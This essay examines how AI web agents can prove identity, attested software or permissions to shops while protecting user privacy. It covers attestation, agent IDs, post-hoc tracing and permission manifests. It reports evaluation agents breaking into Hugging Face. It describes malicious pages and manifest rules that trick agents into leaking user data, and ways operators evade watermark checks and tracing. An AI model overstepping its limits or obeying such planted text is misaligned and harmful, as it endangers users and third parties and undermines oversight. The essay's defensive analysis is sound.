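### "Prove what you are running"

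Attestation could help an agent prove that its software will follow such a rule. It uses a chip to produce signed evidence of the software on a machine:

1. The chip's manufacturer builds a private key into the chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the machine loads the agent's software, the chip records a hash of it, called a measurement. Changing any part of the measured software changes the hash.
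3. The service sends the agent a random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement and the random number. The report can also include a new public key for the conversation that follows.
5. The service uses the manufacturer's certificate to check the signature. It then checks that the random number is the one it sent, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
6. The service compares the measurement with a list of hashes for software that it or an auditor has examined.

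Without the list in the last step, the service learns only that the software has a particular hash. The service also has to trust the chip's manufacturer and whoever examined the software.

The hash can cover different things. *AI Identity* describes several, and they answer different questions:

| What the evidence covers | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A hash of the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training | Which model it is | The agent's instructions and which copy of the model is running |
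| A hash of the operator's instructions | That they match an approved version | Whether someone manipulates the agent later |
| A certificate for the running program | That a trusted program is on the connection | What the program will do next |

A hash of the weights reveals little about the user, because every copy of the model has the same hash. But a hash of instructions written for one person could let services track that person, just as a separate signing key for that person would.

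A more basic problem is that many agents run on more than one computer. Perplexity's Comet, for example, runs in the user's browser, but the model that chooses its next action runs on Perplexity's servers. A report on the user's computer would identify the browser but not the model. The shop would also need a report from Perplexity's servers and a way to link that report to the browser's actions.

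### Testing the agent instead

*AgentDID*, the identity system by Xu and colleagues, combines credentials with a test at the time of the visit:

1. The service sends the agent a new random number.
2. The agent signs the number together with its credentials.
3. The service finds the agent's public key in a blockchain record and checks the signature. It also checks that it trusts the credentials' issuers, that the credentials belong to this agent and that they haven't expired.
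4. The service sets a short task with a deadline. In the paper's example, the agent has to summarise a text, look up the date with one tool and compute a hash of the text with another.
5. If the two have already been working together, each computes a hash of their conversation. The agent signs its hash, and the service checks that the two match.

The task shows that the agent is online and that its tools work, and the hashes show that it hasn't lost part of the conversation. Neither proves which model is running, since any capable model could pass.

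Xu and colleagues propose checking the model earlier, when an issuer prepares the credential. The issuer sends the agent a new prompt and looks in the reply for a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that some developers could build into their models' text. But an operator could pass this test and switch to a cheaper model the next day, while the credential remained valid. The operator could also forward the issuer's prompt to the model it claims to use and run a different one for everything else. The paper's security proof assumes that issuers do their checks correctly and doesn't rule out a later switch. An attestation report made during the visit would be better evidence of which model the agent is using.

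### Proving an instruction without showing it

An agent can give a shop a hash of its instructions when it places an order, and reveal the instructions only if there is a dispute. An arbitrator can then recompute the hash to confirm that the wording has not changed since the order. This would help if, for example, the agent ordered fifty boxes when the user had asked for one.

A service can easily guess a short instruction from its plain hash. Suppose the instruction is "Buy one box of test strips for at most $40.00". A shop that knows the usual wording can find the user's limit by computing the hash for every price from $0.01 to $100.00 and seeing which one matches. An ordinary computer can make those 10,000 guesses in a fraction of a second.

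To stop the shop from guessing the price, the user's side can add a salt, a long random number, to the instruction before computing the hash. SD-JWT credentials protect a date of birth in the same way. A 128-bit salt has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so trying them all with a single price would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion guesses a second. The user's side keeps the salt secret and gives it to the arbitrator with the instruction if necessary. Using a new salt for each order also prevents shops from matching hashes across orders.

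The salted hash proves that this instruction existed when the agent placed the order, but not that it was the only one the agent received. To rule out others, the shop would need attested software that records every instruction the agent receives.

### Does known software make an agent trustworthy?

Attestation can show a shop which software an agent runs, but not whether the agent's judgement is sound. *AI Identity* points out that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so verifying what an agent is doesn't guarantee how it will behave. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, agents that leaked no private information on the first run of a task sometimes did when they repeated it.

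Attested software can also be tricked. If a malicious web page gets the agent to send the user's address to a stranger, the measurement stays the same, because the chip measures the agent's software and not the web pages it reads.

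## When may a service demand more, and can an agent still refuse?

An agent can keep its instructions private and prove only what a purchase requires, but a service may still want more information. One dishonest order for test strips costs a shop little, but a program that places a thousand such orders across a hundred shops can do serious damage, and each shop sees only its own share. If nobody knows who runs the agent, nobody can make its operator stop it or pay for the loss.

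### The case for identifying agents

Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *IDs for AI Systems*, propose that AI systems carry an ID, much as an aircraft carries a tail number. Each ID would belong to an "instance", which is roughly one user's session with the system. Naming the model isn't enough, because one copy may follow harmful instructions or fall under an attacker's control while the other copies behave well. The ID contains a unique identifier and can include several kinds of information, called attributes:

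| Attribute | Example | Why a service might want it | What it could reveal about the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Earlier incidents | To avoid an agent that has caused trouble | When and where the agent was active |
| Properties | Results of safety tests | To judge how easily an attacker could trick the agent | Almost nothing |
| Context | The agent's instructions or memory | To look for harmful instructions | An illness, a budget or anything else they mention |
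| Relationships | Agents that created this one, or that it created | To trace a group of agents to one source | Which tasks belong to the same user |

For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest a description of the system, a record of incidents involving it, and links between each agent and any agents it creates. This list does not include the instructions. They would add a user identifier only where the stakes are high, such as when a company's agent works with critical infrastructure.

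An ID would help most when an agent causes trouble in several places. Suppose an agent malfunctions and starts spamming forums and overloading search engines. Each service can block it, but the agent can move on to the next one. If every service saw the same ID, the operator could tell that their complaints were about one session and shut it down. In another example, an agent creates other agents to make scam phone calls, and the police follow the links between their IDs back to the first agent. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could probably find the first agent by tracing network addresses, so the ID might only save time.

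They think IDs are most warranted for large financial transactions and for contacting people. Even in these cases, they recommend limited experiments and say that services should still admit agents without an ID, perhaps with a limit on how much those agents can do.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) discusses how to connect an agent to a person or company that can answer for it. A trusted third party could keep the name private and release it only when someone needs it, for example for a lawsuit, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. *Private Again* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) similarly suggests that operators keep records that only a court can open.

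IDs could also help attackers. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* warns that a leaked log of IDs could show which agents have valuable users and which websites those agents often visit. An attacker could then plant malicious instructions on those sites. Advertisers and political campaigns could follow a long-lived ID from site to site and try to influence what the agent buys or tells its user.

Google's reCAPTCHA team makes a widely used tool for keeping bots off websites. In *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), its slides for a July 2025 IETF meeting, the team asks for a way to separate the traffic of each person or company behind an operator's agents, using pseudonyms rather than names. Each pseudonym would earn its own reputation, with the operator's reputation as context, so one abuser wouldn't get everyone else blocked. The team writes, "We don't need or want authoritative user identity."

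This comes from a team whose job is to prevent abuse, so it weakens the argument that services need users' names to do that. But it's unclear from the slides whether a user would have the same pseudonym on every site. If so, the pseudonym would work like a permanent customer number. Some anonymous credentials avoid this by providing a different pseudonym for each site, but a user banned from one site could then join another with a clean record.

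### Tracing an agent after it does harm

Services could instead let agents visit without naming anyone and trace only those that cause harm. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, propose a method that relies on the companies that host AI models, because these companies usually keep logs that link each session to a customer's account:

1. A victim reports a harmful agent to an authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team.
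2. That body puts a distinctive mark in something the agent will read, such as a chat message or a web page, and notes when the agent reads it.
3. It asks the model companies to search their logs around that time for the mark.
4. A company that finds a match can warn or suspend the account's owner, or identify the owner to investigators under legal process.

The simplest mark is a unique code, such as an invented case number. In the tests, the search recovered every code the researchers put into conversations or planted on servers that agents were attacking. But software that summarises a web page before passing it to the model can lose the code, and someone who wants to avoid detection can remove it.

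For such cases, the researchers used combinations of ordinary features, such as a caller's mood and topic or a web page's purpose and layout. They picked five features at random from a longer list (30 entries for conversations) and looked for sessions that contained most of the five. "Targeted rewriting" in the table means the agent's operator knows the whole list and replaces every feature on it.

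| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking tasks | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The wrong matches are a serious problem. If 10,000 sessions were active at the right time, a search for a marked web page would wrongly match about 1,060 of them. Requiring all five features would cut that to about 200, but the search would then find only 86.3% of marked pages. Chocron and colleagues therefore treat the result as a list for further investigation, and it would be poor evidence against any one customer.

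A determined fraudster could hide a conversation fairly well by targeted rewriting, though with some loss of performance. In separate hacking tests, rewriting cut the share of challenges the agent solved from 39% to 17%. A fraudster who runs a model on his own computers escapes the method entirely, because no model company has a log to search.

The method might have helped in July 2026, when agents from an OpenAI evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained the attack but had no standard way to tell from the traffic whose agents they were. Their origin became clear only when Hugging Face and OpenAI brought their separate investigations together.

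Tracing afterwards is better for most users' privacy, because the shop never learns their names and the search happens inside the model company. But the model company has to keep searchable records of what its customers' agents read, which may include the customers' mail. Tracing also takes too much work to use over a stolen box of test strips. For losses from fraud, Mukherjee and Chang suggest insurance that pays the victim without anyone having to find the culprit.

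### Does voluntary proof stay voluntary?

Agency law encourages, but does not require, disclosure that an AI agent is acting, according to *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025). However, an agent that is free to choose whether to prove something about itself may in practice have to prove it. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently developed this argument, known as unravelling, in 1981.

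*Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) uses a closed crate that holds up to 100 oranges to show how voluntary disclosure can become hard to refuse. The seller may not lie about the number but can stay silent. A seller with 100 oranges announces it, because the buyer would otherwise assume there were fewer. A silent seller must now have 99 at most, so the seller with 99 speaks up too, and so on down to one orange. Peppet expects the same to happen with personal information. Careful drivers let an insurer monitor their cars in return for a discount, and eventually anyone who refuses looks like a bad driver.

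Suppose that a website expects to lose between $0 and $10 to fraud and abuse from each visitor, with visitors spread evenly across that range. If a visitor proves its expected loss, the website charges it that amount. The website can't distinguish among visitors that offer no proof, so it charges each of them the average expected loss for their group. The charge could be a fee, or delays and extra checks that are just as unwelcome. Providing proof also places a burden of size c on the visitor, in money, effort or lost privacy.

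If nobody proves anything, everyone pays $5. With c = $1, visitors whose expected loss is below $4 can save money by proving it. Once they do, the average loss of the remaining silent visitors goes up, which gives more of them a reason to prove theirs:

| Round | Charge for staying silent | Visitors who now prefer to prove |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $5.00 | Those below $4.00 |
| 2 | $7.00 | Those below $6.00 |
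| 3 | $8.00 | Those below $7.00 |
| 4 | $8.50 | Those below $7.50 |
| Final result | $9.00 | Those below $8.00 |

The process stops at the loss t where proof and silence cost the same. Proof costs t + c. The silent visitors' losses run from t to $10, so their average is (t + 10) ÷ 2. Therefore:

t + c = (t + 10) ÷ 2, which gives t = 10 − 2c

If proof costs c, every visitor below 10 − 2c provides it. All visitors do so when proof is free, only those below $8 do when it costs $1, and nobody does when it costs $5.

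Many visitors provide proof only because staying silent would cost them more, and they end up worse off than before. If proof costs c = $1, a visitor with an expected loss of $6, who used to pay $5, now pays $7 including the proof, because it would pay $9 if it stayed silent. Only visitors with an expected loss below $4 pay less than before. The average payment rises from $5 to $5.80, and the extra 80 cents is all spent on proof. The system might still be worthwhile if it drove abusers away, an effect this calculation leaves out.

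Anonymous credentials let each visitor reveal less, but the formula also implies that fewer visitors will be able to reveal nothing. The credentials make proof easier and less intrusive, which lowers c, so more visitors have to provide it.

Several of the argument's assumptions fail on the web:

- A signature proves who runs an agent, but not how much trouble to expect from it.
- Most websites don't set a price for each visitor. They serve it, refuse it or give it a puzzle to solve.
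- A silent agent may look like a person, so a website that penalised silence would also penalise its human customers.
- Some honest agents can't prove anything. Peppet notes that unravelling can stall if a seller might not know what is in the crate, because the buyer can't tell ignorance from concealment. Likewise, an agent without a signature may have an operator with something to hide, or one who never learned how to sign.
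- Operators don't know whether a website will welcome their agents. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes how silence can be the safest choice when the audience's preferences are uncertain. Since many websites refuse agents that name themselves, a declaration can easily backfire.

Social norms can slow unravelling too. Peppet describes a study of about 3,000 college applicants who could choose whether to submit their scores on the SAT, an admissions test. Black and female applicants were more likely to withhold even reasonably good scores, perhaps because they considered the test unfair. Users who consider identification unfair might also refuse to identify themselves, though Peppet doubts that norms will protect information that is worth money.

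Partial unravelling is the most likely outcome on the web. Large operators can easily sign requests, and websites already seem to treat agents better when they can confirm who operates them. As more of these operators sign, the remaining unsigned agents will increasingly belong to abusers, hobbyists and people who value their privacy, and websites will have more reason to distrust every agent that doesn't sign.

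A law against asking for proof wouldn't prevent this. If employers may not ask applicants whether they plan to have children, applicants who don't plan to can still say so, and employers can draw conclusions about everyone else. Peppet argues that protecting privacy may require limits on how companies use information, even when some people would like to disclose it. For agents, such a rule might forbid shops from charging unidentified visitors more for the same product.

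### Do a few companies decide which agents get in?

When an intermediary such as Cloudflare or Akamai changes its rules, agents can lose access to thousands of websites at once. Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare's Troubling Shift From Guardian to Gatekeeper* warns that large AI companies will pay for access to websites while researchers and small startups lose it. The article is about crawlers, but small operators of agents face the same danger because they have neither the reputation nor the money to negotiate.

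In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi (2025) accepts signed requests as the right long-term method. He objects that Cloudflare both registers and judges the agents, which he considers good for its business but bad for an open system.

A gatekeeper can also be careless about whom it admits. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives the example of TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. A 2009 study found that websites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without.

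Cloudflare answers that its system is open to others. *The age of agents* names Goose, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, among Cloudflare's partners. But Goose comes from the payments company Block, so its inclusion does little to reassure someone who wrote an agent at home.

Cloudflare has also proposed agent registries that anyone could write and any website could use, which it hopes will create an "open ecosystem of curators". It wants customers of AgentCore, Amazon's platform for running agents, to sign their own requests so that websites can judge each customer separately. Cloudflare notes that these signatures don't identify individual users.

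Registries would reduce the intermediaries' power if website owners chose among them. Many owners will probably keep whichever list their intermediary supplies, so the intermediary's defaults will matter more than the owners' right to change them. A free way for small operators to get recognised credentials would help more. *IDs for AI Systems* points to Let's Encrypt, which automated issuing the certificates websites use for secure connections, as a model for people who run their own agents. Without a similar service, these people might have to switch to a large company's agent or lose access.

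### Could websites publish rules for agents instead?

A shop that worries about what agents do could tell them what they may do, without asking who they are. Marro, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents*, propose a file called agent-permissions.json for this purpose. It works like robots.txt, but robots.txt only covers which pages a program may fetch, and the new file covers actions such as clicking a button or submitting a form. The test-strip shop might publish these rules:

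```
{ "verb": "read_content", "selector": "*", "allowed": true }

{ "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#order", "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "human_in_the_loop": true } }

{ "verb": "submit_form", "selector": "#review", "allowed": true,
  "modifiers": { "rate_limit":
    { "max_requests": 2, "window_seconds": 86400 } } }
```

The "selector" picks out part of the page, and an asterisk means all of it. An agent may read everything, but a person has to confirm each order, and the agent may post at most two reviews a day. The software that controls the agent's browser can check each click against these rules, so enforcement doesn't have to depend on the language model's memory.

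The file can also contain guidelines in ordinary language, such as "MUST NOT send direct messages to users", and the address of a programming interface that the shop prefers agents to use. The guidelines can cover behaviour that rules about buttons can't describe, but they work only if the model follows them.

These guidelines give a hostile website another way to manipulate agents. The site could write that an agent "MUST" enter its user's date of birth before reading the page. Marro and colleagues therefore say that agents should treat the guidelines file as untrusted text. An agent can safely obey a rule that restricts what it does, but it shouldn't disclose anything about its user just because a rule requires it.

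The file can't force an agent to comply, so a shop would still need its usual defences against agents that break the rules, but it could stop blocking those that follow them. Marro and colleagues expect the file to appeal more to shops and booking sites than to sites that depend on advertising, which lose money when an agent replaces a human reader, even if the agent follows the rules.

Adoption may be slow. Cloudflare checked the 200,000 most visited domains for standards that help agents and concluded that the web was "not very" ready for them.

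### Should demands rise with the stakes?

A single rule for every agent, such as requiring a signature, is easy for a website to publish and enforce, and operators know in advance what their agents need. But a rule strict enough for a bank transfer is excessive for reading a product description, and relaxing it for every agent would make fraud easy.

Suppose one order in 100 is fraudulent and the shop loses the full price each time. Suppose also that a check would stop all of this fraud but cost each honest customer about $1 in effort and privacy. On $40 orders, fraud costs the shop an average of 40 cents an order, so the check does more harm than good. On $2,000 orders, fraud costs $20 an order, so the check is clearly worthwhile. The check breaks even on orders of about $100.

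Demands that rise with the stakes might look like this:

| What the agent wants to do | Main risk | Reasonable demand | If the agent refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read a public page | Too many requests | A limit on requests, with no identification | It gets slower access |
| Post a review or message | Spam and fake accounts | A label saying that the post is automated, and a pseudonym or anonymous proof that a person is responsible | A moderator checks the post first |
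| Buy something | Fraud and disputed orders | A valid payment and proof of the user's permission | The user confirms the order |
| Order prescription medicine or move money | Injury or theft | The user's verified identity where safety or the law requires it, and approval of the specific act | The user deals with staff directly |

The table follows *IDs for AI Systems* in setting the strictest requirements where an agent can do the most damage. Sometimes the law requires a service to ask for information. American banks, for example, must verify their customers' identities, so an agent can't open an account for someone who won't give a name.

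A sliding scale, unlike a fixed rule, lets a buyer avoid checks by splitting up a large order. If a shop demands proof for orders above $500, a fraudster can place ten orders of $499. To catch this, the shop has to link the ten orders to one buyer, which means tracking buyers who are below the threshold. Anonymous credentials with a spending or request limit could keep count without identifying the buyer. The shop could also apply the threshold to the total value of orders sent to one delivery address, which it already knows.

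### What does refusal cost the user?

Refusing has little value if the only alternative is to go without the service. Mukherjee and Chang consider this a matter of civil rights. A shop that can't identify its customers can't charge them more because of their inferred race, and banning anonymous agents lets it do so again. American law generally allows such bans, but Mukherjee and Chang compare them to the laws that once made free Black Americans carry papers.

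The comparison is strained because people without papers risked jail or sale into slavery, while someone whose agent can't enter one shop can usually try another. The argument is stronger for an essential service with no competitor, such as the only pharmacy that stocks a medicine.

Anonymity also protects imperfectly against discrimination. Mukherjee and Chang acknowledge that a delivery address or a browser fingerprint can undo it. Anonymity also makes any discrimination that still happens harder to prove, because nobody can compare how a shop treats different groups if the shop has no record of who its customers are. People who can't afford a private agent would remain exposed, and shops could concentrate on exploiting them.

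If a shop won't drop an excessive demand, the agent can tell the user what the shop wants and what the same strips cost elsewhere. The user may decide that a lower price is worth the disclosure, but the agent shouldn't make that trade without asking.
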